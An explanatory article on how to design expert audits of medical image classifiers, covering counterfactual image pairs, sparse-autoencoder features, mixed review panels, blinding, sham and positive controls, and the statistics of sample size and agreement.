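How realistic the images seem also depends on how people view them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to pick out synthetic chest X-rays made by two general-purpose image models. No classifier guided these images, so the study is only evidence about realism. When the radiologists viewed images one at a time, they recognised as synthetic 34.0% of those the models had made from a real, normal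 X-ray. Each radiologist then saw the images they had missed beside a real X-ray of the same disease and had to choose the synthetic one. They were right 79.1% of the time for one model and 84.4% for the other (guessing would give 50%).

Experts see the two images of a counterfactual pair side by side, so they may notice and describe generator artifacts that a realism test on single images missed. It makes sense to test realism in the layout the experts will use, and to ask them to flag anything that looks artificial.

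### One attribute at a time

Even in a realistic pair, a striking or familiar change can keep an expert from noticing others. If a mole becomes much darker, a dermatologist may record that and miss a slight change in the skin's texture. Lang and colleagues give this as a reason to vary attributes separately.

The StylEx generator has thousands of internal settings, called style coordinates, many of which control a recognisable aspect of the image. A search procedure turns each coordinate up and down on many images and records the change in the classifier's score, f(x′) − f(x). It selects the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images that this coordinate is enough to explain, and repeats the search on the rest. It discards any coordinate that raises the score when turned either way, because its effect has no consistent direction.

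The generator has to learn from the classifier as well as from the images. *Explaining in Style* compared StylEx with a version trained without the classifier. On retinal images, changing the ten strongest coordinates reversed the classifier's decision for every image with StylEx and for none with the other version, which could draw only healthy-looking retinas. Leaving out a lesion is the opposite of adding an artefact. An expert cannot describe a lesion the generator cannot draw, and nothing in the images would show that it was missing.

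The same paper tested whether people can recognise and name the changes. Participants watched two animations of one attribute and then chose which of two new animations showed the same attribute. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate but one, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses" for a classifier that estimates age from faces.

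This is good evidence that people can name the main change, at least for faces, cats and dogs. It does not show that each coordinate changes only one thing, because participants were asked to name only the most prominent change. A coordinate that added glasses and slightly greyed the hair would have scored just as well. Auditors should ask for every change, even if the answers then agree less.

Varying one attribute at a time can also leave a lot unexplained. For a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs, changing the top ten coordinates together reversed the decision for only 25% of images, and changing forty reversed it for 94%. An expert might therefore name ten attributes correctly and still describe only a small part of what the classifier uses. Also showing some full counterfactual pairs would help indicate how much the single attributes leave out.

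Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, object that naming attributes by hand is slow, and impractical in medicine because it requires so much expertise. Their alternative starts with the names. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, writes a list of attributes arranged from general to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". A diffusion model edits each attribute s into N sample images, and the program computes the classifier's average score:

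f(s) = (1/N) Σ C(g(xᵢ, s))

Here g(xᵢ, s) is image i after the edit and C is the classifier's score. To save time, the program examines the subtypes of only the highest-scoring attributes.

This avoids the naming problem, but an ophthalmologist would still need to look at the edited images, because the name comes from the instruction given to the image editor and not from anyone who has seen the result. If the instruction is "macular hole" and the editor also blurs the retina, the audit will attribute any effect of the blur to the hole. For the ophthalmologist, answering "did anything else change?" takes less time than describing each image from scratch. Like the checklist audit by Rahman and colleagues, this method cannot find an attribute that is not on the list.

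### Real images and the internal features of a model

Real images contain no generator artefacts. Investigators can choose the images that a classifier scores highest, or those that most strongly activate one internal feature. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that may correspond to something recognisable.

Researchers often find such features with a sparse autoencoder. *SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer in microscope slides, shows how this works. A pathology model represents each small tile of a slide as a list x of 1,536 numbers. The autoencoder converts this into a longer list z of 12,288 numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

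z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the error in rebuilding x and the second penalises large entries in z. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, so a few active features describe each tile. Ideally, each feature then stands for one pattern, such as a type of cell. *SCALE* represents each feature by the ten tiles that activate it most.

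A pathologist can say what ten such tiles have in common, but this shows only a correlation with the feature's activation. The ten may share both a kind of gland and a shade of stain, especially if they come from one hospital. The pathologist will probably name the gland, even if the feature responds to the stain. Investigators can reduce this risk by choosing tiles from different slides, including some with moderate activation, and adding similar-looking tiles that do not activate the feature at all. If the pathologist's description also fits the added tiles, it is too broad.

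Experts can name a feature correctly even if it doesn't affect the output. To test whether it does, investigators have to change the feature and measure the result. *SCALE* describes a way to steer a tile towards a feature, using the average of all 12,288 numbers across the ten top tiles. But this average includes any other feature that the ten tiles share, so the changes may again be entangled.

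At the dermatologists' pace of a minute and a half per pair, one pathologist would need about 300 hours to name 12,288 features, which is a reason to use a model instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a vision-language model writes the descriptions, and a separate language model judges whether each feature corresponds to a single concept. The vision-language model receives recorded information about the images as well as the images, so a description could come from the record rather than from anything visible. An expert could check a sample of the descriptions without seeing the records.

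*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) applies named features to the grading of prostate cancer. It cites Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). If the finding in that title holds for medical images, a named feature may be specific to one autoencoder rather than reflect the model it is meant to explain. Investigators should train a second autoencoder and see which features reappear before asking experts to spend days naming them.

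### Eight classifiers and a mixed panel at Google

In a study published in *eBioMedicine* in April 2024, Lang and colleagues used StylEx to show experts one attribute at a time. They retrained classifiers from earlier research for eight tasks. For each classifier, the table gives the number of attributes the experts were shown and the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one (50% is chance).

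| Image | Task | AUC | Attributes left after automatic filtering | Discussed in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 87.3% | 4 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 79.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 70.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 93.9% | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 77.8% | 4 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 70.8% | 3 | 1 |
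| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 96.9% | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Race (Black or not) | 96.1% | 9 | 3 |

The team wanted an AUC of about 80% or more, to be sure that each classifier had learned something relevant, but two of the eight scored near 70%. An expert can still describe what a weak classifier responds to, but the description is less likely to reveal anything about the disease.

The generator had 5,952 style coordinates, far too many to show to anyone. The researchers discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They turned each of the remaining 3,904 up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, half from each class. For each class, they calculated P, the percentage of images whose score moved by more than 0.15. They kept a coordinate if it met both of these conditions:

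- P was above X in both classes, or above 2X in at least one
- turning the coordinate the same way pushed the score in the same direction in both classes

They adjusted X by hand for each classifier, usually to around 10%, aiming to keep about ten attributes. Between three and nine passed per classifier, 42 in total. The panel did not have time to discuss them all, so one expert for each kind of image chose which to take forward, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. The panel discussed 15 in detail.

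The filter tends to keep attributes that affect many images. If X is 10%, a coordinate that strongly affects 8% of images in each class will be removed. An auditor might care a great deal about that coordinate, because shortcuts such as surgical ink or a medical device may appear in only a few images. An attribute's absence from the final list is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

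### How the panel worked

The chest X-ray panel had seven members: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists who study social influences on health, a specialist in human–computer interaction, and a scientist with experience across several medical fields. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist.

The panellists first learned how heat maps and StylEx work. They practised on animations from a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs, in which the ears or the shape of the head changed, and saw some examples that were hard to interpret. They also learned where the medical images came from. Then they saw the attributes one at a time, each as five animated images that showed the classifier's predictions changing. The five images let them look for what all had in common, and the animation made small changes easier to detect. Because the predictions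 were visible, the panellists generally knew in which direction each attribute changed the output, but the clinicians saw at least one attribute, a ring around the cornea, before they knew its direction.

The clinicians reviewed each attribute first and described what was changing. The social scientists went next and could read the clinicians' notes. Everyone then reviewed all the notes independently and searched the literature in their own field before meeting to discuss them. The panel did not force a consensus, and the researchers recorded every explanation that remained plausible. Lang and colleagues explain in a summary for Google Research that the panel sorted the attributes into four categories: known associations, known associations that might need further statistical work, possible new discoveries, and probable confounding or bias.

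The cataract classifier was a positive control, a case in which the researchers knew roughly what the answer should be. A cataract is a clouding of the lens that ophthalmologists can often see in a photograph. The method found two attributes that raised the score, and both are recognised signs of cataract. One was cloudy spokes spreading from the edge of the lens towards the centre, and the other was a dimmer red reflection from the back of the eye. This suggests that the whole process, from generator to expert, works for signs the experts already knew, but it does not show that they would have recognised an unfamiliar one.

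The low-haemoglobin classifier's score rose when the blood vessels on the white of the eye became less prominent, which doctors associate with anaemia. The score also rose when eyeliner on the upper lid became thicker and denser, which is probably a shortcut.

The explanation for the eyeliner developed in stages. The machine-learning researchers described the attribute as "eye makeup". A medical expert then suggested that makeup was a proxy for the patient's sex. The wider panel noticed that only black eyeliner was changing, and the social scientists wondered whether the result would hold for people with darker skin or for other colours of eyeliner.

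The researchers had trained the classifier to predict sex and age as well as haemoglobin, and the eyeliner attribute also raised its prediction of "female". This makes confounding by sex the most likely explanation, but does not prove it. The panel suggested, among other things, dividing the data by sex, as a rough proxy for make-up use, to see if the association remained.

### Specialists alone or a mixed panel

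Lang and colleagues believe that clinicians or engineers working alone would probably have missed some of the findings. They ran no specialist-only panel for comparison, so this is their judgement. The eyeliner case partly supports it. Engineers noticed the make-up and a doctor thought of the link with sex, so the social scientists' contribution was to suggest where that link might not hold.

This suggests using specialists to describe a change in medical images and a mixed panel to interpret it, because an explanation may involve the clinic, the camera or the patients' lives. A mixed panel takes a lot of time, though, because seven or eight people have to attend the same meetings. This may be why the panel discussed only 15 attributes, while DeGrave's two dermatologists worked through 960 pairs each.

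Someone who takes the pictures would also be worth including. The panel linked one chest X-ray attribute to portable machines, which staff use at the bedside for patients too ill to stand. Radiographers see the difference between portable and other X-rays every day, but the list of panellists includes no radiographer. In dermatology, a clinical photographer might be quicker than a dermatologist to recognise that a pink cast comes from a camera setting.

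Reading the clinicians' notes helped social scientists make sense of an unfamiliar image. But once a radiologist has written "widening of the mediastinum" (the central part of the chest), few people without medical training will suggest that something else has changed. Investigators can reduce this influence, and still share the notes, by asking everyone to write one line of their own before opening them.

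### Free text, presets or both

The dermatology audit moved from free text to a menu after 100 pairs. This saves time, but experts may stop looking for anything not on the menu. Researchers can hide the menu until the expert has typed an answer, but the expert will still remember it from earlier pairs. The early pairs, done without any menu, are therefore the best evidence of what experts notice unprompted.

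The form also needs an option for "I see a change but cannot name it". Lang and colleagues found that their animations sometimes showed a change that the experts could not clearly describe or explain. Without this option, an expert who sees such a change must either guess or leave the box empty, which looks the same as "no difference". With it, investigators can count these cases, ask the expert to mark the area, and try other experts or direct measurements. If experts often choose this option for one classifier, its final list of attributes is probably incomplete.

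Practice items show experts how much detail to give. Cats and dogs are a good choice because they teach the task without suggesting what to look for in a medical image. A practice pair in which a mole turns pink would teach the task just as well, but it might make dermatologists look for pinkness in the real images. Including a few changes that almost nobody can name also shows experts that it is acceptable to say they can't name a change.

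### Keeping "what changes?" apart from "why would it matter?"

Lang and colleagues recorded the location of an attribute, its description and the panel's interpretation in separate fields. One attribute in their paper shows why this is useful. It made chest X-rays darker and raised the score for "abnormal". They call these images over-exposed in the results section but refer to underexposure in the abstract and the discussion. Both terms are interpretations of how staff took the X-ray. "Darker" is the description, the part that someone can test by darkening other X-rays and scoring them again.

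The separation matters more when an interpretation could do harm. For the classifier that predicted race, one attribute made the bones stand out more. A radiologist may see this as higher bone density, and some studies report average differences in density between racial groups. The panel refused to conclude that the cause was biological, because nutrition, environment or something unmeasured in the data could also be responsible. If the form had asked only for an explanation, the radiologist might have written "denser bones in Black patients", leaving no record of what they had seen in the images.

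An expert who starts to explain may also leave out differences that do not fit the explanation. It is safer to collect all the descriptions before asking anyone for reasons, and to have the mixed panel interpret them as a separate task.

### The order of the questions

DeGrave and colleagues asked dermatologists which image looked more likely to be a melanoma before asking them to list the differences. Answering the first question brings to mind the usual criteria, such as uneven colour and an irregular border, and may make dermatologists less likely to list hair or a colour cast. Neither DeGrave and colleagues nor Lang and colleagues tested the effect of question order, so its size in such studies is unknown.

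The answer to the melanoma question shows whether the dermatologist and the classifier respond to a pair in the same way. One reason to ask it first is that a dermatologist who has just written down ten differences may no longer answer spontaneously. A better solution is to collect the descriptions for every pair first, then show the pairs again in a new order and ask only about melanoma. The second round should be quick, since it requires one click per pair. Alternating the order of the two questions from one pair to the next would not solve the problem, because the dermatologist would soon expect both.

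### A sample questionnaire

A form for dermatologists who describe counterfactual pairs of moles could read as follows.

**Instructions.** You will see two altered versions of one photograph, A and B. Please describe how they differ. You do not need to make a diagnosis or explain the differences.

Experts practice on three pairs of cat photographs. One pair has an obvious change, one has two changes at once, and one has a change that most people cannot name.

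**Round 1, for each pair**

1. What differs between A and B? Write one difference per line, in your own words, or tick "I see no difference".
2. For each difference, where is it: the mole, the surrounding skin or the whole image? Is it stronger in A, stronger in B, or simply different?
3. Do you see a change that you cannot name? If so, mark the area and write what it resembles, if anything.
4. Does any part of either image look artificial? Mark it.
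5. *(Later pairs only, after questions 1 to 4.)* Does any term in this menu fit a difference that you described, or one that you missed?

**Round 2, the same pairs in a new order**

6. Which image looks more likely to be a melanoma, A or B?

**For the mixed panel, once both rounds are complete**

7. Why might this attribute help a classifier to predict the diagnosis? Give every explanation that you find plausible, including ones that involve the camera, the clinic or the choice of patients.
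8. For each explanation, what result would show that it is wrong?

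## Blinding, random order and control cases

A dermatologist who fills in this form can still give a distorted description. Investigators can reduce errors by withholding information (blinding) and by showing the pairs in random order. They can measure the remaining errors by mixing in control pairs whose correct description they already know.

### What to withhold from the expert

| Withheld | Error it prevents | What it costs |
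|---|---|---|
| Which image the model scored higher | Finding warning signs in the "malignant" image and overlooking them in the other | The expert cannot search for faint changes in a known direction |
| Which model the pair comes from | Repeating earlier remarks about that model, or relying on its reputation | The expert cannot compare a run of pairs from one model, which might make a faint recurring change easier to see |
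| The prediction task | Listing the textbook signs of a disease | The expert may describe a lot of irrelevant detail |
| The true diagnosis of the original photograph | Describing the disease instead of the images | Very little at this stage, though judging whether an attribute is a shortcut requires it later |
| The study's hypothesis | Looking harder for the attribute that the investigators hope to find | The investigators must recruit outsiders and explain the purpose to them afterwards |
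| Other experts' answers | Following the first or most senior opinion | The wording varies more, and someone has to reconcile it |

The prediction task is the hardest of these to withhold. Dermatologists who see a hundred moles will assume that the task concerns melanoma. Photographs of the retina are more suitable, because researchers have trained models to predict many different things from them. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, estimated age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other risk factors for heart disease. They made 100 heat maps for each of seven predictions, shuffled them together and showed them to three ophthalmologists without saying which prediction any map belonged to. (The preprint gives the total as 800, although seven predictions would make 700.)

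The ophthalmologists used a form to tick the features that each map highlighted, rather than describing them in free text. The supplement to the journal version, *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), reproduces the form. The ophthalmologists agreed that the map highlighted blood vessels in 98% of cases for systolic blood pressure, 95% for age and 1% for body mass index. An ophthalmologist who knew that a map concerned blood pressure would expect to see vessels highlighted, so the 98% is more credible because these ophthalmologists did not know which maps those were.

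Blinding the readers did not remove every doubt about these results. For diastolic blood pressure, the figure for vessels was only 29%, far below the systolic figure. This gap is strange because the two pressures tend to rise and fall together, and the main models predicted them about equally well, explaining 36% of the variation in systolic pressure and 32% in diastolic. Poplin and colleagues had trained a separate, smaller network for each prediction to make the heat maps, so the gap may partly reflect chance differences between these networks. The ophthalmologists' descriptions may therefore be accurate for the maps but not for the main models, whose accuracy the paper reports.

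Experts who do not know the task may also spend time on details such as a reflection from the camera. This is a problem when they write free text, but not when they tick boxes. Investigators should not discourage comments on such details too strongly, since the AI system could be using the reflection as a shortcut. They can ask the expert to list the most visible differences first, and set a time limit.

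Investigators need to withhold only information that could bias the answer to their question. In 2026, Wang and colleagues asked four radiologists to tell synthetic chest X-rays from real ones. They gave the radiologists each patient's age, sex, disease and main finding, but withheld which images were synthetic, how many were synthetic, and which program and method had produced them. They withheld the number because four in five images in the first part of the study were synthetic, and a radiologist who knew this could have kept answering "synthetic" until the total looked right. For the same reason, experts in an audit should not know what share of the pairs are controls. The radiologists were not describing what a model responds to, but the same blinding would suit a study in which they were.

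### Describe first, then reveal

Blinding costs less if it is temporary. An expert can work through the pairs in this order:

1. Describe the differences in every pair, after which the software locks the answers. Any question about which image looks more likely to be a melanoma also belongs here.
2. Learn which image in each pair scored higher, and add any differences missed the first time. The software stores these separately.
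3. Learn the task, the model and the true diagnosis, and only then suggest why each attribute might matter.

Experts should describe all the pairs before they see any scores. An expert who learns after each pair that the pinker image scored lower will start looking for pinkness. Only answers locked before the expert sees the scores should count towards an attribute's frequency. Differences added afterwards may be real ones that became easier to see, or the expert may have reported them because they fit the score. Another expert, still blinded, can check them.

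In *Chest Radiographs in Congestive Heart Failure*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2019) followed up an unexpected attribute without unblinding their readers. Their model estimated the blood level of BNP, a hormone that usually rises in heart failure, from a chest X-ray. A generator then redrew the X-ray so that the model no longer predicted a raised level, and a coloured overlay marked what the generator had removed or added. A radiologist and a radiology resident, both co-authors, looked at 100 of these overlays and recorded whether each highlighted an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or cloudy areas in the lungs. Half of the overlays came from a correctly trained model and half from a deliberately overfitted one, which had memorised individual X-rays. The readers did not know which were which.

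The readers noticed a change that their form didn't list: to lower the predicted BNP, the generator often added soft tissue to the chest, as if the patient had gained weight. Jarrel Seah says in RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Visualizes Congestive Heart Failure*, a summary from the society that publishes the journal, that the team was "really baffled" by this. Obesity lowers BNP, so the model had picked up a real association. The team asked the readers to review the overlays again and mark this attribute, still without telling them which model was which. They marked it in 72.5% of readings for the correctly trained model and 16% for the overfitted one.

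The readers now had a reason to look for soft tissue, which may have raised both figures. This could explain the gap between the figures only if the readers could tell the two models' overlays apart.

### Random order in practice

The software should randomly choose which image in each pair goes on the left. Experts will soon work out if the higher-scoring image is always on the right, and will also notice if it alternates sides. They may also describe the second image they look at by comparison with the first, and randomising the sides stops this habit from favouring one direction of comparison.

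Investigators should also shuffle the pairs from different models together, as DeGrave and colleagues did. If a dermatologist had described all of DeepDerm's pairs on Monday and all of Scanoma's on Friday, by Friday they would have been more practised and more tired, and would have settled on certain terms. A difference between the two sets of descriptions might then have nothing to do with the classifiers. Each expert should also get a different order. Otherwise the same pairs will come last for everyone and get the least attention.

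When several models share the same photographs, a simple shuffle may place two pairs showing the same mole one after the other. With five classifiers, for example, each mole appears in five pairs. If two of these are consecutive, the expert may compare the new pair with the previous one. A minimum gap, such as twenty pairs, between appearances of the same mole makes this less likely.

Random order spreads the effects of fatigue over all the models but does not reduce fatigue. A break about every half hour is sensible. At the pace of the dermatology audit, that means a break after each set of twenty pairs. Investigators can check whether breaks are frequent enough by plotting the number of differences an expert lists against each pair's position in the session. They can also repeat some early pairs near the end. If the second lists are consistently shorter, the expert is probably tired.

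Repeated pairs also measure self-consistency, or how often experts give the same answer twice. Seah and colleagues showed their readers all 100 overlays again within a day, in a new order. For an enlarged heart, the kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.78 for the resident and 0.75 for the radiologist. Agreement between the readers was somewhat lower, at 0.64. Experts who cannot reproduce their own answers are unlikely to match someone else's, so self-consistency limits agreement between experts in practice.

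The resident's kappa for cloudy areas in the lungs was only 0.26, which makes the two rounds seem much less consistent than they were. The resident marked four overlays in the first round and three in the second, and a kappa of 0.26 means that one overlay was marked both times. The rounds agreed on 95 of the 100 overlays, but when an expert marks so few, about 93 would agree by chance. When an attribute is rare, a single changed answer can change kappa a lot, so investigators should report the counts as well.

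Experts may remember their earlier answers if they repeat the task on the same day. Waiting a week and swapping the left and right images would make this less likely. Repeat readings should also not be counted as new evidence. The percentages from the BNP study pool 200 readings per model, but these come from only 50 overlays, which two readers each read twice. The study's statistical test allowed for differences between readers and patients.

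### Sham pairs and a corrected rate

An expert who has to say what differs between two images will usually find something. Sham pairs show how often this happens. They look like the other pairs, but their differences do not change the model's output.

One way to make sham pairs is to train the generator twice with the same target score. Another is to use a generator like StylEx and turn up a setting that has no effect on the score. Sham pairs should differ about as visibly as real ones, because experts would immediately recognise two copies of one image and might start treating the task as a test.

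An unchanged score does not prove that a pair is a good sham. A darker mole may raise the score by 0.2 while extra hair lowers it by 0.2, so the total stays the same even though the model responds to both changes. It is safer to change one attribute at a time and check on many images that the score does not change.

Suppose experts name "irregular border" in 55% of real pairs (p) and 20% of sham pairs (s). They would have made some of the reports in real pairs anyway, so we want to know r, the rate at which they name the attribute because of a change that goes with the model's output.

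An expert leaves the attribute out of a real pair only if neither kind of report occurs. If the two are independent, the probabilities multiply:

1 − p = (1 − r)(1 − s)

r = (p − s) / (1 − s) = (0.55 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.44

The corrected rate is therefore about 44%. Subtracting 20 from 55 gives 35%, which is too low because some of the 20% fall on pairs where the expert also had a genuine reason to name the attribute.

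Independence means here that an expert is no more and no less likely to make a false report in a pair that also gives a genuine reason. If false reports still occur in 20% of real pairs but are not independent, r can range from 35%, when they never occur in pairs that give a genuine reason, to 55%, when they occur only in such pairs.

The formula also assumes that false reports are as common in real pairs as in sham pairs, but they may be more or less common. A striking change in colour could distract the expert from other features, leading to fewer false reports, or it could make them suspect other changes too. The corrected rate would be 50% if the false-report rate in real pairs were 10%, and 36% if it were 30%. Because the corrected rate is a rough estimate, it is best reported with both original rates.

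The dermatology audit had no sham pairs, so nobody can correct its frequencies. If its dermatologists would also have noted pinker skin in 20% of sham pairs, the corrected figure for SIIM-ISIC would be about 28% instead of 42%.

The same calculation applies to the results of the X-ray study by Wang and colleagues. The radiologists called 45.0% of the synthetic images synthetic, but also 7.6% of the real ones, so the corrected rate is about 40%.

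These radiologists were evidently cautious about calling an image synthetic, and the formula does not fully correct for that. The usual model of such decisions assumes that a reader's impression of each image varies along a bell curve, and that the reader answers "synthetic" when the impression passes some threshold. If the radiologists had lowered their threshold until they misjudged 20% of the real images, they would have caught about 68% of the synthetic ones. Their corrected rate would then be 60%, even though they were no better at telling the images apart. Investigators should therefore correct each expert's rates separately and be careful when comparing a talkative expert with a reticent one.

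### Positive controls

Sham pairs show how often experts report too much, and positive controls show how often they report too little. A positive control can be a pair with a known change that the expert should notice, such as a mole whose border the investigators have made more irregular. It can also be a whole model, such as the cataract classifier that Lang and colleagues included or a model with a planted shortcut.

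Suppose that experts name "irregular border" in 80% of the positive controls for it. Call this rate h. If the border really changes in a share t of the real pairs, then experts name it at rate h in those pairs and at rate s in the rest:

p = t·h + (1 − t)·s

t = (p − s) / (h − s) = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) ≈ 0.58

So the border changed in about 58% of the pairs, but experts named it for a genuine reason in only 44%. If experts never missed the change, h would be 1 and the two formulas would be the same.

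This calculation works only if the change in the positive controls is about as hard to see as the change in the real pairs. Investigators will be tempted to make the control change obvious, to be sure that the control is valid, but then h comes out too high and t too low. Using several strengths of the same change helps by showing how faint the change can be before experts stop reporting it.

### Models that have learned nothing

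Sham pairs test the expert and the generator. Investigators can test the whole procedure by running it on a model in which there is nothing to find.

Adebayo and colleagues used control cases to test heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), without involving experts. They compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained network of the same design with random weights. In another check, they used a network trained on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the heat-map methods fully passed. The others produced very similar maps whether or not the network had learned anything. For a handwritten zero, many of the maps looked sensible even though the network could do no better than guess.

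The 2018 paper also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using any model. The output closely resembled some of the heat maps. A dermatologist shown such a heat map of a mole might well write "irregular border". The heat map would follow the border, but it would do so for any network.

Researchers still use this check, usually randomising one layer of the network after another, starting from the output. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies it to models of time series, turns it into a score:

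S = −(1/N) Σ_X (1/L) Σ_i SSIM(M(X), Mᵢ(X))

M(X) is the original heat map for input X, and Mᵢ(X) is the map after randomising layer i. SSIM measures how similar the two maps look, and the score averages this similarity over all L layers and N inputs. The minus sign makes a higher score better, since a good method's maps should change when the weights do. The same paper cites a 2021 criticism by Yona and Greenfeld, who found that the result depends on the data and should not be the only basis for comparing methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the check on a new image classifier designed to produce its own heat maps. In the paper's published examples, the maps change a great deal once all the weights are random.

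Investigators can shuffle maps from a randomised network in with those from the trained model to test whether experts describe them differently, which a similarity score does not show. If experts write "irregular border" equally often for both, the remark is not evidence about the trained model. For counterfactual pairs, the equivalent of the randomised network is a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses, as in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

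In 2023, a team split the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, hoping these would be easier to understand than the neurons. A blinded evaluator scored both for interpretability, with the neurons as the control, and gave the features much higher scores. Blinding matters here because anyone who worked on the features will want them to do well.

The team also shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same weights overall, and then extracted features from the shuffled model. Many of these features responded to a single word or word fragment, such as "file" or "nature", and the team could make little sense of the others. So a neat description of a feature does not show that the model has learned anything. The team seems to have judged the shuffled model's features without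 blinding. It would have been better to mix them in with the rest for the blinded evaluator.

### A deliberately overfitted model

The overfitted model in the BNP study is a less extreme control. The readers reported heart-failure signs much more often for the correctly trained model:

| Attribute the readers reported | Correctly trained model | Overfitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 76.5% | 32% |
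| Fluid around the lungs | 23.5% | 8% |
| Cloudy areas in the lungs | 17.5% | 6% |
| None of these | 20% | 63.5% |

The differences for the heart and for fluid were statistically significant, but the difference for cloudy areas was not. This is good evidence that expert readers can tell a sound model from one that has memorised its data, at least when the two models differ this much.

It is not safe to use the 32% as the false-report rate in the correction formula, because the overfitted model had still learned something about heart failure. Its AUC on unseen X-rays was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the correctly trained model, so it may really have responded to heart size in some images. Measuring how often the readers report an enlarged heart for no good reason would require a model trained on shuffled BNP results.

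### Checking that the blinding held

Experts may work out what investigators have withheld. In an example from Seah and colleagues, the overfitted model's overlay only altered edges, while the other model's overlay marked the heart and soft tissue. A reader who noticed this pattern could have guessed which overlays came from the overfitted model. The readers were also authors and knew which result the study expected.

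A simple way to check blinding is to ask the experts to guess what was hidden from them. In *Evaluation of GPT-4’s Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, four radiologists rated the written conclusions of X-ray reports without knowing who or what had written them. They also had to guess whether each came from a human or an AI system, and to justify the guess. In an audit of five classifiers, investigators could show each expert a sample of pairs and ask which ones came from the same classifier and which were shams. These questions should wait until the descriptions are complete, because they encourage experts to look for clues.

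If experts guess better than chance, the reasons they give may reveal the leak, such as a slight blur in one generator's images. Investigators can then retrain that generator, or at least check whether the main results hold for the pairs that experts guessed wrongly. But dermatologists will often guess correctly which image in a pair scored higher when the classifier responds to the same signs as they do, even if nothing has leaked.

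## How many cases and how many experts

The number of images and experts a study needs depends on its aim. To list everything a skin-cancer classifier responds to, an auditor needs many varied images, because experts cannot report an attribute that never appears. Estimating how often each attribute appears also requires enough experts for their individual habits to average out. Comparing two classifiers usually requires the largest study, because both estimates are uncertain and the difference between them may be small.

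### The chance of missing an attribute

Suppose that an attribute differs in a share q of all the counterfactual pairs that a generator would produce. The chance that it is absent from n randomly chosen pairs is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If surgical ink differs in 3% of pairs, the chance that it differs in none of 100 pairs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The dermatology audit had about 100 pairs for each classifier and kind of image.

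The expert also has to notice the ink. An expert who notices it only 30% of the time will report it in 0.9% of pairs (0.03 × 0.30). The chance of never reporting it in 100 pairs is then 0.991¹⁰⁰, about 40%, and reducing that chance to 5% again takes 332 pairs.

These figures are for one attribute. If a classifier responds to twenty rare attributes and the study has a 5% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is 64% (assuming the misses are independent).

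The benefit of more pairs depends on why experts notice the ink only 30% of the time. If every expert sometimes overlooks it, more pairs will help. But if three experts in ten always recognise it and the other seven never do, a study with one expert has at least a 70% chance of missing it, even with a thousand pairs. The chance is at least 49% with two experts and at least 17% with five.

### How often an attribute appears

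If experts report an attribute in a share p of n pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. For an attribute reported in 42 of 100 pairs, the interval runs from 32% to 52%.

The formula works badly for rare attributes. For 2 reports in 100 pairs, it gives an interval from −1% to 5%, although a frequency can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.6% to 7%. If there are no reports, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so an attribute that nobody reports in 100 pairs could still appear in about 3% of pairs.

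A second expert who describes the same pairs does not double the sample, because both experts are looking at the same differences. If m experts describe the same n pairs and the correlation between their answers is ρ, their annotations are worth

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, 200 annotations from two experts on 100 pairs are worth 200/1.6 = 125. Ten experts on those pairs would produce 1,000 annotations worth 156, and no number of experts could take the total past 100/0.6, or about 167.

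DeGrave and colleagues calculated each frequency as an average over the photographs and the two dermatologists. Their figure for pinker skin was 42%. If the correlation between the two dermatologists' annotations of the same photograph was 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 33% to 51%. Treating the 200 annotations as independent would give 35% to 49%, which is too narrow.

Even the wider interval applies only to those two dermatologists, and others might note pinkness more or less readily. Suppose individual dermatologists' frequencies vary around the average for the profession with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of two dermatologists then has a standard error of about 7 points from this variation alone, and more pairs will not reduce it. Including both kinds of error widens the interval to 26% to 58%.

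Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* how much raters' habits can matter. They simulated studies by resampling real crowd ratings, and compared a good model with one whose answers they had partly randomised. In one dataset, people had rated social-media comments for toxicity in batches of twenty. When the simulation ignored who had rated what, 500 ratings were enough to identify the worse model by its accuracy. When it kept each batch together with its raters, the same comparison took 2,500 ratings. The fivefold increase may not carry over to dermatologists describing images, but it would still be a mistake to treat one dermatologist's answers as independent.

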